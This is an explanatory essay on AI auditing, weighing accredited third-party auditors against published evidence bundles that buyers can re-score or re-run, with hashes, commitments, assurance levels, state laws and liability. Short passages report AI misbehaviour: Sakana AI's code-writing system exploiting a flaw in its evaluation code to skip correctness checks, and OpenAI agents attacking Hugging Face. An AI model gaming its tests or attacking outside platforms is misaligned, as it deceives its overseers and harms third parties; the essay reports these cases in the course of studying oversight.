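# Can buyers re-run AI audits instead of trusting the auditor?

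## Who checks AI systems, who pays, and what it means to replay a check

AI assurance is work by a party other than the developer of an AI system that gives others grounds to believe a claim about that system. The developer makes or sells the system, an auditor checks it, and a buyer relies on the auditor's report. Buyers include hospitals, banks, public bodies that purchase software, and insurers that price the risk of software failure. The field has no settled vocabulary. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, puts assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying under one heading. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between them. Verification confirms a specific claim, evaluation measures or characterises a system, and an audit is a systematic examination that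 can include both.

The business is small but growing. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising a British government roadmap, puts the UK market at just over 524 companies and about £1.01 billion in 2024. Far fewer people test the most capable models for dangerous behaviour. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that do this testing, estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had a few hundred full-time staff between them. Demand is likely to rise because six large American companies have voluntarily promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

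Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot to answer patients' questions. The developer hired an auditor, who wrote 1,000 dangerous medical requests, such as asking how to get opioids without a prescription. The auditor tested the chatbot on them and reported that it refused 98%. The hospital receives this percentage, a short description of the method and the auditor's name. It did not choose the auditor, has no contract with it, and has not seen the prompts or the answers.

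### Who pays the auditor

Outside auditors are a response to the older problem of developers testing their own products. A developer has the best access to its product, and NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from a US government telecommunications agency, described in-house evaluation as more mature than independent evaluation. The agency still thought in-house evaluation was unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

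The outside assessor, however, works on the developer's terms. OpenAI described its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It lets assessors test early versions of its models, sometimes without the usual safeguards, and lets some of them read a model's reasoning. It offers every assessor direct payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and it states that payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they write for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving it for publication. In the contract excerpts OpenAI released, confidential information includes the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement.

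An auditor who gains from a favourable finding has a conflict of interest. Payment by the developer creates this conflict even without a bribe. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose the next contract to a more accommodating rival, and knows this when deciding whether a doubtful answer counts as a refusal. Brundage and colleagues argue that setting a fee regardless of the result only partly solves the problem, because the auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on the result. They fear the "rubber stamping" that they see in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, though this evidence comes from another field. They also concede that little research exists on whether other ways of paying auditors work better.

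The hospital's auditor could raise the refusal rate without lying. It could write prompts that almost any chatbot would refuse, count as a refusal an answer that opens with an apology and then gives the advice anyway, or dismiss a bad first run as a technical fault. An auditor could defend any of these choices individually.

The audited company normally pays the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades the auditor's independence from 0 to 3. Self-review scores 0, and review by a second team that reports to the same managers scores 1. An outside organisation paid by the audited company scores 2, the grade the paper gives most third-party audits of algorithms today. A score of 3 requires that someone else appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI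 Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers would typically select and pay their certifiers under the licensing schemes that American legislators have proposed or enacted. Those schemes would therefore mostly score 2.

An auditor that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on them for access, which can influence it much as a fee does. METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, is funded mainly by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, although it makes heavy use of free access to their models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and non-public information. To its credit, METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships with the companies had shaped the exercise. Any participant could withdraw silently, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting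 redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions.

### A score, a property and an organisation

The hospital's 98% is a test score, meaning that a particular model refused 980 of 1,000 prompts on a particular day. Because the test has already happened, anyone with a good record of it can check whether the score is right.

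The hospital wants to know whether the chatbot on its own website will refuse dangerous requests from its own patients. The score alone does not show this, because patients write differently from auditors. They misspell drug names, switch languages and ask again after a refusal, and the hospital's copy of the chatbot may carry instructions that the tested copy lacked. Evaluators usually divide the argument connecting a score to a deployed system's behavior into two parts. Construct validity concerns whether the test measures the concept it is supposed to measure (here, whether refusing these prompts amounts to being safe), and external validity concerns whether results under test conditions hold in real ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses both terms. It is guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation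 and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guidance puts refusal testing outside its scope, so the hospital's auditor would have to look elsewhere for a procedure.

Other claims concern the organisation. The developer may state that it tests every update before release, or that it warns customers within a day when a safeguard fails. No set of prompts can confirm either statement, so the auditor has to read internal records and interview staff. NTIA recommended that an audit cover both whether the system performs as claimed and suits its setting, and whether the company monitors it periodically and has it reviewed by someone with real power who did not build it. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, similarly distinguishes by scope between the model, the application around it and the governance of the whole.

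### Re-scoring, re-running and checking a proof

Replaying a check means repeating all or part of it from published evidence to see whether the reported result follows. The hospital's test had two stages. The auditor first generated outputs by giving the chatbot each prompt and storing its answer, then scored them by marking each answer as a refusal or a failure and counting the marks.

Re-scoring repeats only the scoring, so the hospital needs no access to the chatbot. It downloads the 1,000 stored answers and the scoring code, runs the code on an ordinary computer and checks whether it gets 980. If the scorer is a fixed program, the same files should give the same count every time. If another language model did the marking, the auditor must also store that model's verdicts, because a second marking might differ. Staff can also read the answers themselves. A pharmacist might find, for example,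 that thirty answers scored as refusals go on to name a dose, which the percentage would not show. But the hospital must still trust the auditor that the named chatbot produced the answers, that the file is complete, and that no earlier run with a worse result was discarded.

Re-running an audit means giving the chatbot the same prompts again and comparing the new result with the reported one. The hospital then has its own answers and does not need the auditor's, but it has to trust the developer more. A commercial chatbot usually runs on the developer's servers, so the hospital has to assume that the model is the same one the auditor tested and that the developer has not since trained it on the prompts, which are now public. Even if everyone is honest, the two counts may well differ because models are nondeterministic, meaning they can give different outputs to the same input. A new count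 of 974 therefore does not by itself prove that anyone was dishonest.

Researchers who release this kind of evidence already distinguish re-scoring saved results from running the system again. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), on auditing AI agents that use software tools, calls these "bundle replay" and "execution rerun", and treats whether the evidence supports the claim as a separate question. In *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that AI agents leave behind, the agents' runs vary, but anyone can reproduce the analysis of those runs from the released files. Re-scoring is also much easier to offer. The evidence released with *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking how an outside contractor has fine-tuned a model, includes 1,689 source files but lists 172 large model files without including them. A reader can therefore recompute the reported summaries but cannot redo every audit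 from scratch.

Checking a proof doesn't require repeating the work behind it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. Cryptographers have built similar proofs for long computations. Whoever does the work also produces the proof, and checking it takes far less effort than the work did. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else about the secret inputs, which for a chatbot would include the numbers that make up the model. In principle, the hospital could confirm that one particular model produced these answers, and that 980 of them count as refusals under a stated rule, without holding the model. It would have to trust the mathematics and software of the proof system, and it would need some reason to think that the model in the proof is the model on sale.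 It would also have to trust the auditor's choice of prompts, as it would after re-scoring the answers or re-running the same 1,000 prompts.

### Hashes, commitments, signatures and logs

A replay is worth little if someone can change the evidence after it was recorded. The tools that guard against such changes are older than the AI industry.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If the auditor prints the hash of the answer file in its report, the hospital can hash its own download to check whether it has the same file. Hashes can also protect a long series of records. In *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a verifier recomputes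 a chain of SHA-256 hashes from the raw records of a run, and one mismatch at any position invalidates the whole run. According to the paper, an intact chain shows that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the record came from the process named in it.

A commitment is a hash that someone publishes in advance. Before the test, the hospital's auditor publishes the hash of the prompt file but keeps the file private, so that the developer cannot coach the chatbot on it. Afterwards the auditor releases the file, and anyone can hash it. If the hashes match, the auditor has not quietly replaced fifty prompts on which the chatbot did badly. *Hearsay* worked this way. It froze its design before any run, and when it later added a batch of runs, it committed the rules for the batch, with hashes, before the first of those runs.

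A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a certain secret key. The auditor signs the report with that key, and the hospital checks the signature with a matching public key, which can test signatures but cannot make them. If someone at the developer changes 93% to 98% in the report before it reaches the hospital, the check fails. A valid signature identifies who vouched for the report, but the report can still be false.

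An auditor could still commit to five lists of prompts, test all five and reveal only the most flattering. A transparency log would make this harder to hide. It is a public record that anyone can add to, but nobody can remove or change an entry without being noticed. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole log. Outside witnesses keep copies of that hash, and deleting an entry later would produce a different one. Web browsers already rely on such logs, in a system called certificate transparency, to expose wrongly issued website certificates. If auditors had to log every commitment before testing, people could see five entries but only one published result and ask why, although the log would not show tests that the auditor never entered.

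Ghanem and Al-Bander rank evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand, and independently witnessed logs reach the second-highest of their four grades. These logs expose tampering after a file's hash is recorded but not fabrication beforehand, because an invented answer file can be hashed just like a real one. The highest grade requires a record produced in sealed hardware or, once the technique matures, one accompanied by a proof of the computation.

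The hospital's problem has three competing answers. The first is to supervise auditors through accreditation (formal recognition by an oversight body that an auditor is competent and impartial) and penalties for bad work, so that buyers can rely on an auditor's report. The second is to publish an evidence bundle, which contains the prompts, answers, code and settings needed for a replay, so that buyers can check the result themselves. The third is to show that the test ran as reported, so that nobody has to repeat it, using zero-knowledge proofs or enclaves (sealed parts of a processor whose operator should be unable to read or alter the code inside).

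## The case for accredited and supervised auditors

Supporters of supervised auditing argue that buyers cannot check the most useful parts of an audit by replaying a file. An auditor chooses what to examine, reads documents the developer would never publish, questions the staff and signs the conclusion. The hospital in the earlier example could re-score the chatbot's stored answers, but those answers would not show why the auditor tested that version, or what the developer's engineers said when asked whether patients would get the same one.

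Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses what it examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the company. A developer rarely runs only one system, so an audit of its best-behaved product can miss a riskier one made for a particular customer. The same model can behave differently after the developer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. Safe components can make an unsafe product, because a model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help when other software feeds it the task in pieces. A company may also guard its public service well but store the model carelessly, so that a thief could run it without safeguards. In all of these cases, the hospital could re-run the audit from its file, get the same result, and still miss the problem.

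To catch such errors, an auditor needs material that a company cannot easily publish. Brundage and colleagues list incident reports, decision logs, records of how the company uses its computing hardware, and versions of the model without safeguards. Some of this is commercially valuable, some is protected by privacy law, and in biology even the test questions and answer keys may be dangerous to release. An auditor with a duty of confidentiality can see all of it. Merging companies already use a similar arrangement, in which "clean teams" read confidential files but take no part in the business decisions those files could influence. METR has read the unredacted version of an AI company's safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

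Auditors also need room for judgement, since important problems may appear only during the audit. An auditor who hears in an interview that staff sometimes skip a release check can ask for the records of the last ten releases. If the company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors may when a client withholds records. A buyer with an incomplete file can also be suspicious, but usually has no right to demand the rest.

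These arguments are strong for claims about an organisation and weaker for a test score, which anyone with the file can check. Brundage and colleagues still want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps and reach a similar conclusion. They differ from advocates of published evidence mainly over who should hold the evidence.

### How accreditation works

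Accreditation already covers one kind of AI audit. In December 2023 two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which a company governs its AI work. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body as its auditor. The auditor first reads the company's documents, then uses interviews and records to check whether employees follow them. The certificate usually lasts three years, and the auditor returns at least once a year during that period.

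A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, supervises the auditor. It applies ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. The second standard adds requirements for AI, including what an audit team must know about the technology. The accreditation body's assessors read the auditor's files and watch its staff work with clients, and the body can suspend or withdraw the auditor's accreditation. The general standard also bars an auditor from certifying a management system it helped design until at least two years after the consulting ended.

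The hospital could check its developer's certificate by looking up which body issued it and whether a recognised accreditation body had approved that auditor for ISO/IEC 42001. It would learn that a supervised outsider had found that the developer had a working system for managing AI risks, but not how often the chatbot refuses dangerous requests, because the certificate covers the company's procedures and not its products.

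ISO/IEC 17025, the accreditation standard for testing laboratories, would suit the refusal test better. But a laboratory needs a sound test method before anyone can judge how competently it applies one, and an accredited laboratory could still run a poor test correctly. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

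Accreditation also leaves the developer choosing and paying its certification body, which in turn pays the accreditation body. An accreditation body has many customers, so it depends less on any one of them than a small auditor does. In the United States, however, several accreditation bodies compete for business, whereas each EU country appoints only one.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a leading AI company state how thoroughly the auditor looked, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), because a certificate does not show this. The costs below are their own estimates, which they call highly uncertain.

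| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor might conclude | What could escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests of one system found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own evaluations give the reported results, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
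| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has tried to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

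At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 it relies mainly on direct evidence: it re-runs a sample of the company's evaluations, interviews staff in several departments and checks that the model it tested is the one in use. At AAL-3 it gets access to every model, to training data and to relevant internal communications. AAL-4, the most demanding level, borrows from arms control, with unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and destroying sample chips to look for tampering. It also depends on tamper-evident logs and on hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of the code it has loaded. Other people propose this same technology as a substitute for trusting auditors.

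A stated level would give the hospital information that the 98% doesn't. If the level were AAL-1, the hospital would know that the developer could have hidden a problem from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want a certificate to lapse or drop to a lower level when the developer changes something important, but they concede that there is no agreement on how large a change should count.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for the time being, and only early pilots had reached AAL-1. The levels are preliminary, and Brundage and colleagues offer no evidence yet that two auditors at the same level would reach the same conclusion. They list such agreement among the things the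 field should start measuring.

### Supervising the auditors and paying them

The independence rules tighten as the level rises. An AAL-1 auditor only has to disclose its conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, it should also be accredited, disclose the terms of its engagement, and avoid relying too heavily on one client for income. Staff who move between auditor and developer should wait before working on audits involving their former employer. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. At every level, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other specialists take part if they disclose their holdings. A complete ban might leave too few auditors, because many people who understand these systems own such shares.

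Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The AI body would set standards subject to government approval, accredit auditors, and fine them or revoke their accreditation for serious violations. Its inspectors could give a second auditor the same access as the first and have it repeat the audit. This would be a private replay by a qualified auditor, and it would catch a first auditor who had omitted a bad run without disclosing it, if the developer's own records showed that run. Many of the body's members would come from outside both AI development and auditing, to guard against capture by the industry.

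Brundage and colleagues leave open how to pay for ordinary audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This would stop developers from picking a lenient auditor or dropping a strict one. That could raise an audit from grade 2 to grade 3 on the independence scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander use, provided the auditor also had enforceable rights of access. Researchers have tried a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

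The clearinghouse would also help auditors who cannot afford the work. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it used an OpenAI model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI provided the access for free. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the office of California state senator Jerry McNerney, values that access at about $400,000. An auditor with money from a common fund could have paid for the access or chosen another company's model.

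The proposal has two weaknesses. Joining is voluntary, so companies with the most to hide can stay out unless customers or the law push them to join. The clearinghouse would also answer to the federal government, and the Federation of American Scientists itself says recent Supreme Court decisions are reducing federal agencies' independence and expertise. To address this, the federation would have private auditors do the technical work under government oversight, but political pressure could still affect which auditors get accredited.

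Britain has taken a more gradual approach. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three models for raising quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It favoured starting with individuals and planned a code of ethics and a skills framework for them, but the government that published it left office in 2026. Professional certification would show the hospital that its auditor had suitable training, but not whether her employer had pressured her in order to keep a client. None of the three models changes who pays for the audit.

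### What American state law requires

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if it qualifies after that date. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), so it covers few companies.

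Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires the auditor every year and may pay it, but may not tie the payment to the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer may insist that the auditor read these on the premises without taking notes. The report must describe the auditor's methods, name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

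The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which covers the developer's published safety framework and its transparency reports. The developer writes the framework. The law lists the subjects the framework must address but doesn't require any particular level of safety, so the auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept its own promises. The framework concerns only catastrophic risks, which are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, such as help with building a biological weapon. It doesn't cover the hospital's question about opioid requests.

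The Act also provides little supervision of auditors. It demands "demonstrated competence" and "generally accepted auditing standards", but it does not require accreditation or assign a state body to approve auditors. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The auditor therefore sees the secrets, as supporters of private access want, but the people who might judge the auditor's work do not. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the profession the law describes does not exist. Illinois has given it until 2028 to form, and Brundage and colleagues agree that the profession still lacks detailed, generally accepted criteria.

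California has started by passing laws on auditors. The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and AB 1405 was enacted the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. It provides for "independent verification organisations", which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. According to an article that McNerney's office republished, written before the governor signed the bill, the state has until 1 January 2028 to certify these organisations.

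AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the California bills. On these accounts, SB 813 does not require developers to buy audits, but California controls who may sell them. The register's usefulness to buyers will depend on whether the state examines auditors' work or only records their names.

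Virginia has so far ordered only a study of licensing AI auditors, and a federal licensing bill is still a draft, so neither obliges developers to do anything yet. The Transparency Coalition says that Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to recommend a way of licensing independent auditors. The coalition expects a bill in early 2027. DLA Piper describes another new Virginia law, SB 384, more cautiously, as a study of whether such a system is feasible and what effects it would have. DLA Piper also reports that the draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

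### The White House accord

The nearest deadline comes from a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord set no dates, but Stan reports that the White House published some in December, after its AI task force met the companies.

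By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. This order is odd because a company can choose its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor might apply.

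Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it does not define independence, specify who is qualified to make the assessments or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks. Customers might still read the favourable report as a general endorsement.

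Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain if the White House required accreditation. Desai's article discloses this. The December list, as Stan reproduces it, independently supports her point about definitions, since it contains only a commitment to hire an external auditor. Her proposed remedy deserves more caution. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate". Such rules would keep out incompetent firms, but they would also favour established ones, and a developer could still choose the most accommodating approved auditor.

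She gives the example of a product offered jointly by the AICPA, the main American body for accountants, and AIUC, the organisation behind a certification for AI agents called AIUC-1. An accountant examines a company's security controls, and technical testers test its AI agents every quarter. A buyer would get an accountant's opinion on the organisation and recent test results for its product, which partly answers the objection that certificates cover only procedures.

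### Who is liable when an audit misleads

Supporters of this approach count on auditors having something to lose. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But an auditor's collapse does not compensate the people who relied on its audits, and their right to sue is narrower than the comparison suggests.

The developer is the auditor's client and can sue for breach of contract or careless work, but it has little reason to sue over a report that was too flattering. The hospital has no contract with the auditor, and courts have long hesitated to let outsiders sue over careless financial audits. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender could not recover from accountants for negligence after relying on a balance sheet they had certified, although it left open a claim for fraud. In *Caparo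 v. Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords ruled that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who used the audited accounts to decide whether to buy its shares. Many American courts follow a somewhat wider rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, which protects a limited group of people if the auditor knew the report was meant to guide them.

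By analogy, the hospital's claim against the auditor would be strongest if the auditor knew that the developer wanted the report in order to sell to this hospital, or to a small group of hospitals. The claim would be much weaker if the hospital had found the report on the developer's website. Legislatures can widen this liability. For example, the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue accountants who certified misleading accounts for a share offering, unless the accountants can show that they investigated reasonably.

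The Illinois General Assembly's Act has no penalty for an AI auditor who does the work badly. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The Act gives buyers no new right to sue, but it doesn't change their existing rights.

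Brundage and colleagues worry about too much liability as well as too little. Auditing firms are small compared with the companies they examine, and a single lawsuit from a developer could ruin one, so auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They suggest legally protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice, while ensuring that somebody remains liable for harm. This protection would make the threat of lawsuits a weaker reason to trust auditors. Trust would then depend more on an oversight body that could fine or expel them, which the United States does not yet have for frontier AI.

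The law on misleading evidence bundles is even less developed. Suppose the hospital's auditor publishes genuine answers and working code but leaves out an earlier, worse run. Every replay gives 980, and nothing in the file is false. The hospital would have to argue that the bundle, together with the claim it supports, was a misleading half-truth. It would also face the same difficulty as any outsider who sues over a careless report. A fraud claim would be more promising if the auditor had hidden the run deliberately, but the hospital would first have to discover the run.

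A developer that publishes the bundle to promote its product is easier to hold liable, because laws against deceptive advertising cover misleading omissions. Illinois's ban on misleading statements might also apply, but it covers only frontier developers' statements about catastrophic risk or their own safety frameworks, and it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The hospital's simplest protection is its purchase contract. If the developer warrants in the contract that the 98% figure is accurate and that the bundle includes every run, the hospital can sue for breach without proving that the developer was careless.

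Publishing the evidence could even help the auditor defend against a negligence claim. Under the *Restatement*, people who were careless in relying on a negligent statement cannot recover their losses. The auditor could argue that the hospital had the answers, the code and the settings, and should have checked them. Courts have not settled whether that argument would succeed against a hospital with no staff able to read this material.

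## The case for evidence that buyers can re-run

If the hospital can recompute the 98% from the auditor's own files, it can check that number without relying on the auditor's honesty, care or independence from whoever paid for the audit. Under supervision, the hospital has to trust an accreditation body that trusts the auditor, and either could be mistaken or under pressure. Supporters of replay want buyers to rely on them as little as possible.

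Supporters also point out that a single person can disprove a false result once the evidence is public. An auditor who misleads an inspector may have fooled the only outsider with access, whereas any customer, competitor, journalist or student who reads published evidence closely could find the error. Whoever finds it needs no reputation. For example, she might point to an answer that the auditor marked as a refusal although it names a dose, and anyone who doubts her can open the same file. Even a rival company with an obvious motive for finding faults can therefore be a useful checker.

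In February 2025, a Twitter user found a problem with results from Sakana AI. The company had announced an AI system that writes low-level code for graphics chips, with reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard software. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the user examined some of the generated programs and saw that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it skip the check for correct answers. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then admitted the problem. The case shows that one reader can be enough to expose an error, but it doesn't show how many published errors nobody has looked for.

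Stored answers also let outsiders apply a stricter standard than the original test did. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and automated tests decide whether a model's fix works. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that paid reviewers who maintain three of the projects, covering 95 of the tasks, would have rejected many fixes that passed the tests. The fixes came from runs that the research group Epoch AI had already published, so nobody had to run the models again. A pharmacist could review the hospital's 1,000 answers in the same way.

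*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should routinely publish every test item, the conditions, the model's answer and the score for each answer. Its accompanying archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models in one format, which is good evidence that publishing this data is feasible for research tests. Commercial developers may be less willing to let an auditor publish embarrassing answers.

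Makers of record-keeping tools argue most strongly for evidence that buyers can re-run. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, from the maker of a tool called Vaara, says "A record a stranger can recompute is evidence," whereas a record that only its author can vouch for is documentation. *What can an enterprise buyer actually verify about an AI product?*, which promotes a toolkit called Assay, advises buyers to ask a vendor for one signed bundle about one real decision and check it offline. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes software that replays an agent's recorded run from its log and stored model responses, without calling the model again. All three describe what the tools are for, and none reports a buyer catching a false claim this way.

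### Committing to the plan and recording every answer

The replay procedure starts before the test, when the hospital's auditor writes down which model it will test, which 1,000 prompts it will use, how many attempts each prompt gets, what counts as a refusal and what happens if the connection fails. The auditor then publishes a hash of this plan. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, places this registration after the evaluator has built the test and before the first run. It also calls for checking beforehand that the items and scoring code are ready. Registering the plan before the first run matters because an auditor who has already seen the answers can often find a reasonable-sounding rule that improves the score.

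During the test, the auditor records every answer, error, timeout and repeated attempt, so that each planned prompt has a record. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) shows why these records must be checked against the plan. Zhu and Chang tested AI agents in simulated hotel sales and committed to a list of 30 sales before the runs. Each record contained a hash of the one before. When they removed the last record, the other 29 still formed an unbroken chain, because no later record depended on the missing one. Their checking software detected the gap only because the committed list had 30 entries, and it returned "inconclusive" instead of a pass. Likewise, if the hospital's plan lists 1,000 prompts and the bundle holds records for only 985 of them, the hospital should treat the result as incomplete, even if every signature is valid.

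Recording each sale added only about 10 kilobytes of storage and 0.02% to the model's running time. But one operator held all the signing keys in this trial, and Zhu and Chang concede that no such system can detect a sale the operator never recorded.

### What goes into the bundle

A bundle should let a stranger rebuild the claim without asking the auditor for anything. Zhu and Chang tested what this requires on 1,392 records from earlier simulated sales. They sorted the evidence into 13 groups and removed one group at a time. Each removal made at least one of 12 claims impossible to decide. The conversations and reported outcomes alone could not settle any of the 12. To calculate a buyer's gain from a sale, for example, a checker also needs the private value that the simulation gave the room. Zhu and Chang had listed in advance which evidence each claim needed, so the experiment confirms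 that their software follows that list, and other kinds of test need their own lists.

For the hospital's refusal test, the list would look like this:

| Item in the bundle | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | The developer advertises a chatbot that is "98% safe", although the test measured refusals of one list of prompts |
| The plan and its earlier hash | The auditor changes the pass rule after seeing the answers, or drops a bad run |
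| Every test prompt | A result from the 500 easiest prompts passes for a result from all 1,000 |
| Every answer, including failed and repeated attempts | The hospital can add up the auditor's marks but cannot tell whether they are right |
| The mark for each answer | The hospital gets a different total and cannot find the answers that caused the difference |
| The scoring code and its version, or the marking model and its instructions | Two versions of the scorer give different totals for the same answers |
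| Settings, such as hidden instructions, length limits and attempts per prompt | The best of ten answers passes for a single answer, or a re-run differs for an innocent reason |
| The software around the model, such as filters and tools | The hospital credits the model with refusals that came from a filter its own copy lacks |
| The model identifier and the date of the run | The developer points the same product name at a newer model, and nobody can tell which one the auditor tested |
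| The hash of each file and the auditor's signature | The auditor replaces a file, or denies having published it |

Published evaluations often leave out much of this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The two evaluations ran the model with different software, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi could not decide which score to cite. They then graded twelve well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each disclosed its tests. The eight papers on AI agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave a hash identifying the exact software environment. One person did all the grading in a single pass, so another grader might get somewhat different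 averages.

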